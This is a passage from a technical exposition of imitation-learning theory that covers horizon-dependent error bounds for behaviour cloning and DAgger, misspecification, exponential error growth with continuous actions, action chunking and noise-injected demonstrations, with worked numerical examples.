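The lower bound still holds if the learner can ask the expert what to do during its n episodes. Once the learner departs from the expert's action, it enters the bad state, where it can learn nothing from the expert. To learn the most from an episode, it must therefore follow the expert's advice at every step, which yields the same data as a recorded demonstration.

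This does not contradict the DAgger guarantee, because the recoverability constant u is of order H in the hard problem. Knowing that the expert is optimal does not help either, because the expert here already earns the highest possible reward.

### What knowing the dynamics adds

A learner that knows the dynamics can find the expert's action in each state of the hard problem without a demonstration, because only one action avoids the bad state. In other problems, the learner may be unable to identify the right action but can still plan a way back after a mistake.

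Rajaraman and colleagues designed *MIMIC-MD* for this setting, with a deterministic expert. The "MD" stands for minimum distance. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. It copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half at the same step.
3. It looks in the second half for episodes that reach a state missing from the first half. From these, it estimates how often the expert occupies each state and takes each action afterwards.
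4. It chooses the remaining actions to bring the imitator's own frequencies, which it can calculate from the dynamics, as close as possible to those estimates.

The expected loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n. For H = 100, the horizon factor falls from H² = 10,000 to H^(3/2) = 1,000. A second upper bound, of order H√(|S|/n), also holds and is lower when there are few demonstrations.

The improvement comes from how little the algorithm has to estimate. By step t, the expert has reached an unfamiliar state with probability of at most about |S|t/n, and the learner can calculate everything else by simulation. Estimating frequencies over |S| states from n samples usually leaves an error of order √(|S|/n). When the frequencies add up to only |S|t/n, the error shrinks to:

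√(|S|/n) · √(|S|t/n) = |S|√t/n

Adding this up from t = 1 to t = H gives |S|H^(3/2)/n.

The 2020 paper proves a lower bound of only |S|H/n for known dynamics, using a task in which the state never changes. If the demonstrations missed the starting state, the learner has to guess at every step, and knowing that the state will stay the same doesn't help.

Rajaraman and colleagues closed this gap in 2021 by proving that growth of order H^(3/2)/n is unavoidable for tasks with three or more states. The simplest version of their example has four states. An episode usually stays in a waiting state, but at each step it has about a 1/n chance of reaching a fork. One action at the fork leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that never gives a reward. The expert's choice at the fork varies unpredictably from step to step. For a constant fraction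 of the steps, the demonstrations will contain no visit to the fork, so the learner cannot know which action the expert would choose there at those steps.

Each unknown choice changes the chance of ending up in the rewarded state by about 1/n. Like coin flips, the learner's guesses vary at random, some better than the expert's choice and some worse, so H of them typically add up to an error of order √H/n, rather than the H/n that would result if every guess did harm. Over H steps of reward, the total error is of order H^(3/2)/n. With only two states, the loss of MIMIC-MD is at most of order H log H/n.

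The follow-up paper also shows that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time, which had been unclear because the probability of an episode is a product of H action probabilities. The method still works with approximate dynamics, but the resulting error is added to the limit, so an inaccurate simulator can leave a loss that more demonstrations do not remove.

Knowing that the expert is optimal helps here, although it made no difference with demonstrations alone. An imitator can never beat an optimal expert, so lucky guesses no longer offset unlucky ones, and a small average loss means the loss is usually small. For one target state at one step, the follow-up paper's *MIMIC-MIXTURE* algorithm computes two policies that copy every known expert action. One reaches the target as often as possible, and the other as rarely as possible. The algorithm then mixes the two in a proportion estimated from the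 demonstrations. On average, the imitator's chance of reaching the target differs from the expert's by an amount of order 1/n, whatever the horizon.

For three-state tasks that give a reward only at the last step, this gives a loss of about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. However, each target needs its own mixture. The paper leaves open whether a single policy could match the expert's frequencies in all states at once, which would reduce the loss to order |S|H/n.

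### Counting errors by episode

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic lower bound for learning from demonstrations alone depends on what the learner assumes about the expert. The paper starts with a finite set Π of candidate policies instead of a list of states. For example, Π could contain every setting of a neural network's weights at a fixed numerical precision. The paper assumes realizability, which means that the expert's policy is in Π. R denotes the range of the total reward in an episode.

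The learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on the demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R with 1,000 demonstrations and at most 1.4% with 10,000.

The idea is easiest to see when all the candidates are deterministic too. Suppose that one of them disagrees with the expert somewhere in a share d of the expert's episodes. The probability that it gets through n demonstrations without a disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−dn). The probability that any candidate this bad gets through is therefore at most |Π|e^(−dn), and this equals δ when:

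d = log(|Π|/δ)/n

The expert's own policy matches every demonstration, so the learner can reject any candidate that doesn't. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it chooses matches the expert throughout all but a fraction d of episodes, and loses at most R in each of the rest.

The share of episodes containing a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the imitator is acting, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The share measured on the expert's episodes therefore also applies to the imitator's own episodes, which determine deployment loss.

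The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and then multiplies by H to bound the chance of a mistake in an episode, which can overstate the danger considerably. For example, two policies for a 100-step task can both have ε = 0.01 on the expert's states, even though one is wrong at every step in 1% of episodes and the other is wrong at a single step in every episode. The second policy is much more dangerous if a single mistake is fatal, but it is much easier to catch because any one demonstration reveals it.

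In this simple case, 0-1 loss would do just as well, because zero training error also means that the candidate matches every demonstrated action. Log loss matters when the candidates output probabilities, so that a single unlikely action does not rule a candidate out. The probability of an episode is the product of the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, which are the same for every candidate. Minimising the summed log loss therefore selects the candidate under which the complete recorded episodes were most likely.

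Standard statistical results then limit the *squared Hellinger distance* between the imitator's episodes and the expert's. If P(o) and P*(o) are the probabilities of episode o under the two policies, this distance is:

D² = Σ (√P(o) − √P*(o))²

D² is zero when the two distributions are the same and two when they have no episode in common. Under realizability, it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most 4R · D² when the expert is deterministic.

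### One policy or a separate policy for every step

The two results agree once we count the candidate policies. If a policy takes the same action every time it visits a state, there are |A|^|S| candidates, and log|Π| is |S| log|A|. If the action can also depend on the step, there are |A|^(|S|H) candidates, and log|Π| is H times larger. With 12 states, two actions and H = 100, the number of candidates rises from 4,096 to 2^1,200.

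The theorem multiplies log|Π| by R, which is of order H if every step can earn a reward of one. The growth of the loss with n and H is then:

| | Total reward between 0 and 1 | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | 1/n | H/n |
| A separate policy for each step | H/n | H²/n |

The bottom-right entry is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues. Their hard problem depends on the expert using a separate policy at each step, because the expert's action in a rare state at step 6 then gives no information about its action in that state at step 7. If the expert always took the same action in a given state, a rare state would have nH chances to appear in the data instead of n. For H = 100, the probability of missing it would be about e^(−100).

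If we made the states rarer, giving each a probability of 1/(nH) at each step, the demonstrations would still miss about 37% of them. The imitator's chance of reaching a missed state during the episode would be only of order |S|/n, so the loss would be of order |S|H/n.

Most imitation learners in practice belong in the top row, since they use the same network at every step. For these, Foster and colleagues prove that a loss of order H/n is unavoidable in some problems, even with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. This holds even if the learner can query the expert and knows the dynamics, and the recoverability constant is only one. So no interactive method can improve on log-loss behaviour cloning for every set of candidate policies.

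A version of DAgger still helps when each step has its own policy. Its loss is then of order u · log|Π|/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with H · log|Π|/n for behaviour cloning. When all steps share one policy, its guarantee is of order uH · log|Π|/n, which improves on behaviour cloning only if u is well below one.

Interaction can also help in ways unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can easily correct a bad first one. DAgger only has to learn the correction, whereas behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern. In another example, a learner can identify the expert among several candidates in only a few episodes by deliberately going to a state that the expert never visits. They call these examples somewhat contrived and leave open how often similar cases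 arise in practice.

Long tasks can still be hard under the theorem, because log|Π| can grow with H even for a shared policy. If a longer task needs a more complicated expert, the learner needs a larger set of candidate policies to include that expert. Foster and colleagues found that loss did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walker and an Atari game, but in both tasks a longer episode only required more of the same behaviour.

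### Experts who act at random

When the expert acts at random, a small average loss no longer implies a small loss on a typical dataset. Suppose the first action determines whether the total reward is H or 0, and the expert chooses between the two actions by flipping a fair coin. An imitator might take the good action with the same frequency as the expert did in n demonstrations. Its loss averaged over many datasets is zero, because the demonstrations are as likely to contain too many good actions as too few. But in a single dataset, the observed frequency typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), so the imitator's expected reward is about H/(2√n) above or below the expert's. For n = 100, this difference is 5% of H.

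Rajaraman and colleagues studied the average loss of MIMIC-EMP, an algorithm that takes each action as often as the expert did in the same state at the same step, and acts uniformly at random where it has no data. It minimises log loss when the set of policies is unrestricted. Its average loss is at most of order |S|H² log n/n, which is nearly the same as the bound for a deterministic expert.

The quadratic bound cannot prove this result because the observed action frequencies approach the expert's probabilities slowly, with an error of order √(|A|/n) even when there is only one state. The proof instead considers a policy that, in each state, copies the expert's action from the first demonstration to reach that state. That action was drawn at random from the expert's policy, so on average over datasets, copying it is as good as letting the expert choose, and only the unseen states add to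 the average loss.

Foster and colleagues give a limit that holds for most datasets. Up to constants, and with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ σ · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log n · log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward. At each step, the expected future reward after the expert's chosen action may differ from the average over the actions it might have chosen. σ² is the expected sum of the squares of these differences over the episode. It is zero for a deterministic expert, and in the coin example it is H²/4.

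The first term falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Every learner has a loss of at least order σ/√n on some problem, even if it can query the expert and has only two candidates to choose between. Since σ can be of order H, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of steps can still grow as H², even with a shared policy. If no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a constant c in either direction, σ is at most c√H, and a number of demonstrations proportional to H is enough.

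### When no candidate matches the expert

For a fixed horizon and a fixed set of candidates, all of these upper limits fall to zero as n grows if the candidates include the expert and any dynamics the learner uses are exact. The limits describe how a statistical error is amplified, and more data can remove that error. This guarantee no longer holds under *misspecification*, when the expert is not among the candidates.

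*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* separates the loss into three parts, caused by imperfect optimisation, too few demonstrations, and the lack of a candidate policy that can copy the expert. More data cannot reduce the last part. It arises, for example, when a driver responds to hand gestures at a junction that the car's software cannot recognise, or when a humanoid robot learns from a person whose body moves in ways the robot's cannot.

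The remaining question is whether the horizon amplifies this floor. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied guarantees of the form:

D²(imitator, expert) ≤ C · D²(best candidate, expert) + an error that vanishes as n grows

The reward lost is at most R · D, so if C were constant, the horizon would not amplify the floor. For log loss, however, C can provably grow in proportion to H, even with unlimited data.

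An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Suppose 1% of episodes take place on an unusual kind of road. Candidate A copies the expert perfectly on ordinary roads, but on unusual ones it gives the expert's action a probability of 1/100 at each step. Candidate B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.96 on every road. The average log loss per step is 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.046 for A and 0.041 for B, so the learner chooses B, and more data makes that choice more certain.

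If the imitator samples its actions from these probabilities, B matches the expert throughout 66% of 10-step episodes but only 1.7% of 100-step episodes. A would match the expert throughout at least 99% of episodes at either length. But if A gave the expert's action zero probability on unusual roads, a single episode on such a road would make its log loss infinite, however rare those roads were.

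In general, C is of order H · log W for log loss, where W is the largest ratio between the probability the expert gives to an action and the probability a candidate gives to it. The guarantee also gets worse as the permitted chance of failure shrinks, but Rohatgi and colleagues remove this dependence by training on several separate parts of the data and choosing among the results. When the expert is a model whose probabilities the learner can read, mixing those probabilities into the training loss replaces log W with a term that grows only logarithmically in H and n.

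Another statistical method, the *ρ-estimator*, keeps C constant. It compares two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a whole episode, and converts this ratio into a score between −1 and 1. A single episode can therefore shift the comparison only slightly, however improbable it was under one of the candidates. But the learner has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, and this computation is impractical for large sets of policies.

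Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can keep C from growing in proportion to H. The result covers some interactive methods, including forward training. But the proof uses a problem in which each step has its own policy and the best candidate's D² is only 2^(−H). For H = 20, that is about one in a million, and 20 times that is still very small. The result therefore shows a limit in principle, whereas the growth they prove for log loss also occurs when the best candidate's error is large enough to matter.

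A completely different algorithm might do better, but probably not by much in reasonable time. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for a simple family of sequence models no polynomial-time algorithm can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out an algorithm for which C grows like √H. For sequences with only two possible actions per step, they give an algorithm that learns K steps as a block and reduces C to order H/K, but computing time rises steeply with K.

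Whether the floor appears to grow with the horizon also depends on how we measure the distance to the best candidate. Foster and colleagues note that if the best deterministic candidate has a 0-1 loss of ε on the expert's states, the deployment loss can be of order RHε even with unlimited data, which becomes H²ε when every step carries a reward. If they use a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence between whole episodes, the remaining loss is of order R times the divergence, without the factor of H. But this measure counts candidate A as extremely far from the expert because of the tiny probabilities on unusual roads, so the same imitator starts with a much larger error and the task is no easier.

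*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* examines what a learner can do if it can also act in the environment. If the dynamics are known, the learner can run a tournament between all pairs of candidate policies, which leaves an error floor that grows only linearly with the effective horizon. This tournament is infeasible for neural networks. The paper also cites a proof that, without further assumptions, some problems need exponentially many queries to the expert or the environment.

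The paper's practical algorithm, GUITAR, learns a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, then improves the imitator by practising from states in the demonstrations. Its guarantee contains a floor of H · ε_Π, where ε_Π is the worst-case gap, over current policies and reward functions, between the best improvement the candidates can make and the best improvement any action could bring. If ε_Π stays constant as tasks get longer, the floor grows linearly instead of quadratically. This does not require the candidates to reproduce the expert's actions, as long as they can find others that work about as well. A car that cannot read hand gestures will make some mistakes however it is trained, and the paper argues that the learner must interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are serious.

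## Continuous actions and exponential growth of error

For discrete actions, the guarantees that deployment loss grows at most polynomially with the horizon H depend on exact agreement with the expert. When an action is a real number, such as a steering angle or the force in a robot's joint, the loss can grow exponentially with H, even in a system that looks easy to control.

### Why exact agreement is out of reach

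Suppose the right steering angle depends on one number z between 0 and 1, such as the curvature of the road, and never changes faster than z does. With n demonstrations, the learner can fit a curve through the recorded points. Neighbouring points are about 1/n apart, so the typical error between them is of order 1/n, and the squared error is of order 1/n².

The 0-1 loss, however, stays at one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this by building the expert's policy from more than n waves with random heights. After n recordings, at least one combination of heights is still unknown. At almost every new value of z, the right angle could therefore lie anywhere in a continuous range, and any guess has probability zero of being exactly right.

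With an error rate of one, the quadratic bound H²ε becomes H², which is more than the largest possible loss. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss has the same problem, because the Hellinger distance between the imitator and the expert stays at its maximum. Their theorem still applies to a network whose weights have finite precision. But with a million 32-bit weights, log|Π| is about 22 million, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than roughly 177 million demonstrations.

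Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but it leaves a rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues' results imply that this error can also grow exponentially.

### Stability

How much a small error matters depends on whether the system shrinks it or enlarges it. In control theory, a system is *exponentially stable* if the effects of any disturbance fade at least as fast as some fixed percentage per step. To make this exact, run the same system twice, with states sₜ and actions aₜ in one run and s′ₜ and a′ₜ in the other. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs:

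‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C · ρᵗ · ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σ C · ρ^(t−k) · ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖

with the sum running from k = 1 to k = t. The first term limits what is left of a difference in the starting states. The sum limits what is left of every difference in the actions since then. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, an action error of 0.01 at every step can never push the state more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 off course.

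A system is stable on its own if the inequality holds for any fixed sequence of actions. It is stable under a policy's control if the inequality holds when the policy reacts to the state at every step and aₖ is a disturbance added to the policy's action. Stability under the expert's control is the continuous counterpart of recoverability, since it limits the lasting damage from one wrong action.

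If the system is stable under the imitator's control, small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the imitator's action also never changes more than L times as fast as the state, the extra cost of an episode is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error summed over the episode. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, this factor is 30 for any horizon. However, a system that is stable under the expert's control may not be stable under an imitator that differs only slightly from the expert.

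### An exponential lower bound

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns learners that return a *simple* policy, meaning one whose average action varies smoothly with the state, with slope at most L and curvature at most M. Any random noise the policy adds must have the same distribution in every state. Simple policies include deterministic smooth policies and smooth policies that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

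Let εₙ = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables in the function the learner has to estimate and s ≥ 2 is the number of derivatives with known bounds. Unlike ε, which is an average per step, εₙ describes the error summed over an episode. The theorem states that there is a family of problems, all of them stable both on their own and under the expert's control, with two properties:

- Some learner that returns simple policies has a training error of at most a constant times εₙ on every problem in the family.
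- Every learner that returns simple policies has, on at least one problem in the family, an expected extra cost of at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05^H · εₙ and 1/(ML²).

When s = k = 2, εₙ = 1/n, so 10,000 demonstrations give εₙ = 0.0001. The table leaves out the constants and compares exponential growth with the factor of H that multiplies the summed error in the quadratic bound.

| Horizon, H | 1.05^H | 1.05^H · εₙ | H · εₙ |
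|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 0.0011 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 132 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 150 | 1,508 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 189 | 10,111 | 1.0 | 0.019 |

Exponential growth at this rate overtakes the factor of H only after about 93 steps. By step 189, it has multiplied the error by 10,000. A car that makes 20 decisions a second reaches that step in under ten seconds, although the figure of 1.05 comes from an artificial problem, not from measurements of a car. The fixed threshold can stop the growth earlier. If ML² is 100, the lower bound levels off at 0.01 after about 95 steps.

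For a fixed horizon, the bound falls to zero as n grows, so the exponential growth amplifies error but does not impose a minimum loss. However, offsetting it takes a very large amount of data. In this example, ten times as many demonstrations allow only 47 more steps at the same loss. Going from 200 steps to 400 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many when the loss grows as H²/n.

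As with the earlier minimax bounds, the hardest problem in the family may change with n, so the formula does not predict the learning curve on any one task. The imitator exceeds a loss of this order with at least a fixed probability, so the large losses do not come only from very rare episodes. The bound holds even for infinitely long recordings.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, y and z, and an action with two parts, a₁ and a₂. The figures below use 0.4 for the one free parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction.

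| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.4y + 0.6z + a₁ | −0.9y + 0.6z + a₁ |
| Next z | −0.6y + 0.2z + a₂ | 0.2z + a₂ |
| Expert's a₁ | −1.4y − 0.6z | 0.9y − 0.6z |
| Expert's a₂ | 0.6y | 0 |

With no action, both systems settle to zero. Each expert also stabilizes its own system, bringing y to zero in one step and shrinking z by 80% per step. If the experts swapped systems, y would grow by a factor of 2.3 each step.

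Suppose every demonstration starts with y = 0. Under either expert, y stays at zero and the recorded action is always a₁ = −0.6z and a₂ = 0, so the two systems produce the same recordings. These recordings contain no information about the right response when y is not zero.

A smooth imitator that copies these recordings must respond to small deviations with roughly a₁ = my − 0.6z, for some slope m. The term −0.6z cancels the effect of z on y, which leaves:

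- in system 1, next y = (1.4 + m) · y
- in system 2, next y = (−0.9 + m) · y

For y to shrink, m must be between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2. No value satisfies both conditions. With the best compromise, m = −0.25, y grows by 15% per step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.0001 reaches 1 after 66 steps.

Copying a good expert can destabilize a system that is stable by itself. In system 1, y alone would grow by 40% per step, but it lowers z, which then pulls y back. The copied action −0.6z removes this effect of z on y. The expert compensates by cancelling y directly, but the demonstrations never show this part of its policy.

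The argument also needs something to push y away from zero initially. In the full construction, half the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows a curved function that the learner can estimate only to within about εₙ. After this action, the expert lands exactly on zero, while the imitator misses in the y direction by its estimation error.

The learner could avoid this growth by taking no action near zero, since both systems settle on their own. But then it would no longer copy the expert's response to z. If a smooth policy departs from the expert enough to prevent the instability, it incurs an error of at least order 1/(ML²), which gives the theorem its fixed threshold.

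### What the learner would need to know

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses recorded states, actions and costs to look for a policy with low cost, instead of copying the recorded actions. The lower bound still applies, because the proof assumes only that the final policy is simple, and nothing about how the learner uses the demonstrations. The cost function is also the same for every problem in the family, so knowing it does not help to identify the system. The lower bound also applies to methods that infer a reward function from the demonstrations, unless they try out actions in the environment.

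Knowing the dynamics would eliminate the exponential growth of error. A learner that knew it was in system 1 could restrict its search to policies that stabilize system 1, and the factor C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) would then limit how much its errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may be computationally inefficient. Knowing the dynamics helps less with discrete actions, where it improves the worst case only from H² to H^(3/2), even when the knowledge is exact.

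In the two-system example, the learner is missing very little information. It could identify the system by observing one step from a state where y is not zero, or by asking the expert about one such state.

### Abrupt and randomized policies

A policy that isn't simple can hedge between the two systems. The response −1.4y brings y to zero in system 1, and 0.9y does so in system 2. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to combine responses like these:

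- An alternating policy uses −1.4y on odd steps and 0.9y on even steps. One of the first two steps brings y to zero, and y then stays there.
- A policy with memory observes how y changed over one step, works out which multiple of y the system added, and cancels it from then on. It doesn't need a list of candidate systems.
- An abrupt policy chooses the response according to the size of y, switching from one band of sizes to the next. If the response is wrong, y grows into the next band, where the response is right. With suitable bands, y never grows by more than a factor of about 5.3.
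- A randomized policy flips a coin at each step. Half the time y becomes zero for good, and otherwise it grows by a factor of up to 2.3.

Under the randomized policy, the average size of y still grows by up to 15% per step, because y becomes enormous in a few runs. But the cost is at most one per step, which limits how much those runs add to the average cost. If y starts at 0.0001 and its size is capped at one in each run, the average never exceeds 0.0005.

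Randomization protects only partly against this growth. For a wide class of smooth policies whose noise may depend on the state, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss of order min(1.05^H · εₙ, εₙ^(1−c)) for some constant c between 0 and 1. Their measure of loss here gives more weight to rare, large failures. Randomization can therefore stop the exponential growth with H, but by this measure the loss on long tasks still falls more slowly with n than the training error does.

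All these policies work on the construction behind the main theorem, so the restriction to simple policies is necessary. It is less clear why training would produce them, since the demonstrations contain no state in which the hedging matters, and reducing training error therefore does not favor an alternating policy over a smooth one. In simulations of the hard system, diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, did better than a network trained with squared loss, but no theorem guarantees that they will hedge correctly.

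### Action chunking

A policy that uses *action chunking* predicts several actions at once and executes them before observing the state again, so it reacts less often. This can help in the two-system example, because the imitator's reactions cause the instability.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent the error from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own. The total squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most the squared training error times a constant that does not depend on H.

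While a chunk runs, the system shrinks any deviation. Each time the policy observes the state, it can enlarge the deviation again by responding badly. Suppose this response multiplies the deviation by at most 10, and the deviation then shrinks by 10% per step. Over a 22-step chunk, the deviation is multiplied by at most 10 × 0.9²², or about 0.98, so it ends slightly smaller than it began. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement, but it is also proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the deviation shrinks each step (0.9 in this example), so it becomes very long when ρ is close to one.

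The guarantee requires the policy to execute the chunk, so predicting 22 actions and replanning after the first is not enough. The theorem also assumes that each chunk contains the actions that some stabilizing policy would take in an imagined system, which need not resemble the real one. This ensures that the plans made from two nearby states converge, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not explicitly enforce the assumption.

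Many robot arms are plausibly stable without feedback. If the policy outputs target positions, a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards each target and damps small disturbances. Without such a controller, chunking can worsen performance, as Zhang and colleagues found with a simulated running robot.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many recorded states, Goyal added a small error to the first action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how far the arm's path moved from the original. Goyal counted a state as stable if the fitted trend clearly showed the difference at least halving over 24 steps, and as unstable if it clearly showed at least a doubling.

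At most 5.5% of the states were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states. The rest were neither, mostly because the trend was too weak. Over the first eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable, since the difference typically grew quickly and then levelled off. Letting the policy replan at every step did not help much. Confidently stable states were even rarer, at 3 to 88 per task.

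These measurements do not refute the theorem's assumption, because the constant C allows some initial growth and a slow decay would fall in the middle group. With ρ = 0.98, for example, a difference shrinks by only 38% over 24 steps. But at that rate, a chunk would need about 114 steps to offset a tenfold enlargement, and the policies for six of the 12 tasks produced chunks of only eight actions. So if chunking helps on these tasks, the theorem probably does not explain why.

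*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that does not require deviations to shrink. Suppose the state has drifted by d, the policy's action changes by at most as much as the state it observes, and the next state's drift is at most the current drift plus the error in the action. A one-step policy can then choose an action wrong by d + ε, so the drift can reach 2d + ε. Doubling at every step gives a loss of order 2^H · ε.

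If the policy instead chooses k actions from a single observation, the error in each action still depends on the drift d at the start of the chunk. After k steps, the drift is at most d + k(d + ε), so it grows by at most a factor of about k + 1 per chunk. The loss over the episode is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε. For H = 100, the factor multiplying ε is about 10³⁰ for one-step policies, 4 million for chunks of 20 and 2,601 for chunks of 50. The bound is still exponential in H for any fixed k, and becomes polynomial only if chunks lengthen in proportion to the task. It also assumes that the policy predicts the last action of a chunk as accurately as the first.

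The same bound holds for a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from using older observations, which contain less accumulated error, rather than from making fewer decisions. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, one-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. On a harder tool-hanging task, chunked policies succeeded 75% of the time and delayed policies 52%, so older observations don't explain all of the benefit.

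### When the dynamics are unstable

If the system is unstable without the expert, no change to the policy or the learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth of error on every problem. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the expert removes any deviation in a single step. Yet for every learner without further access to the expert or the environment, the family includes a problem on which the extra cost is at least a constant times the smaller of 2^H · εₙ and one. This holds even if the learner's policy is abrupt, randomized or chunked, or has memory. With εₙ = 0.0001, 2^H · εₙ first exceeds one at H = 14.

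In this family, the system enlarges any deviation and rotates it in an unknown direction. The expert knows the rotation and cancels its effect, but the demonstrations never contain a deviation, so they give the learner no information about the rotation. The rotation also changes during the episode, so a policy with memory cannot use past observations to infer the current rotation.

The proof requires enough dimensions that a guessed correction is nearly at right angles to the true deviation. The condition is H ≤ e^(d/8)/2, where H is the number of steps and d is the number of dimensions, so 14 steps require at least 27 dimensions. In one dimension there are only two possible directions, and the hedging policies can still work.

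### Learning how the expert recovers

The remaining option is to change what the demonstrations contain. We can use the stability inequality to work out what the learner has to know. Suppose the system is stable under the expert's control, and take all the states within a distance r of the expert's path. If the imitator's action differs from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)r/C in all of these states, the imitator never leaves this neighbourhood. As long as it is inside, its action errors can move it by at most:

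Σ C · ρ^(t−k) · (1 − ρ)r/C ≤ r

Low error on the path is not enough to meet this condition. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the permitted error is 0.1r. If two policies agree on the path but their slopes differ by 1, they can disagree by r at a distance r from it, which is ten times the permitted error however small r is. If their slopes on the path also agree and their curvatures differ by at most 1, they disagree by at most r²/2, which is within the permitted error for any r up to 0.2.

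*TaSIL* (Taylor Series Imitation Learning; Pfrommer and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains the imitator to match the derivatives of the expert's policy as well as its actions. In the two-system example, the derivative with respect to y is −1.4 or 0.9, and knowing which would identify the system the learner is in. The method is practical when the expert is a program whose derivatives a computer can calculate, but a human driver cannot report how much more they would have steered if the car had been a centimetre further left. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement exceedingly strong.

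Demonstrations that are spread out around the path can provide the same information indirectly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning then avoids exponential growth, even if the system is unstable on its own. The expert's states must have a probability density that changes gradually over a convex region containing nearly all of them. The expert and the imitator must be smooth, the expert must stabilize the system, and the training error must already be small. The extra cost is then at most of order:

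H · (training error + √w)

where w is the probability of a state outside the region or close to its edge, and the constant depends on the stability and smoothness of the problem. More demonstrations reduce the training error but leave √w unchanged. For w = 0.0001, this term is 0.01 before multiplying by H and the constant. The recordings in the two-system example fail the condition completely, because they all lie on the line y = 0.

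A careful expert rarely produces such spread-out data, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise during the demonstrations. The expert chooses an action, the system receives that action plus noise of size σ, and the computer records the intended action. If noise moved y to 0.1 with z at zero, the expert's next a₁ would be −0.14 in system 1 and 0.09 in system 2, so one noisy step would be enough to distinguish the two systems.

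They prove that the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most of order H/σ² times the squared training error, measured on an equal mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations. The system need not be stable on its own, and the data can be collected in one round, without rollouts of the imitator. This is consistent with the lower bound for unstable systems, which applies when the learner has only recordings of the expert's normal behaviour.

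The noise enters the system through the actions, as the imitator's own mistakes do, so it spreads the data furthest in the directions where those mistakes grow fastest. It therefore does not have to cover every direction equally. The expert also supplies the right response, which was not the case with Pomerleau's shifted road images.

Some of the demonstrations must be clean. Zhang and colleagues show that if every run is noisy, an error can remain however small the training error becomes. In their example, one clean demonstration distinguishes two experts, but when the action has many dimensions, noisy runs almost never do unless there are enormously many. The resulting squared deviation is at least of order σ⁴ times the square of the policy's curvature. Reducing the noise shrinks this lower bound but makes the expert's corrections harder to learn. Adding clean runs removes the bound, so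 σ can be as large as the problem's smoothness allows.

The method also requires smooth dynamics and a smooth expert that can keep control despite the noise. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

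## Deployment in an environment the demonstrations did not cover

With enough demonstrations, an imitator rarely meets an unfamiliar state in the expert's own environment, because it seldom errs and the demonstrations include nearly everything the expert would encounter there. In a changed environment, even a perfect copy of the expert can reach states that the demonstrations never included. Part of the deployment loss can then remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner has from the original environment.

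### Two experts with the same demonstrations

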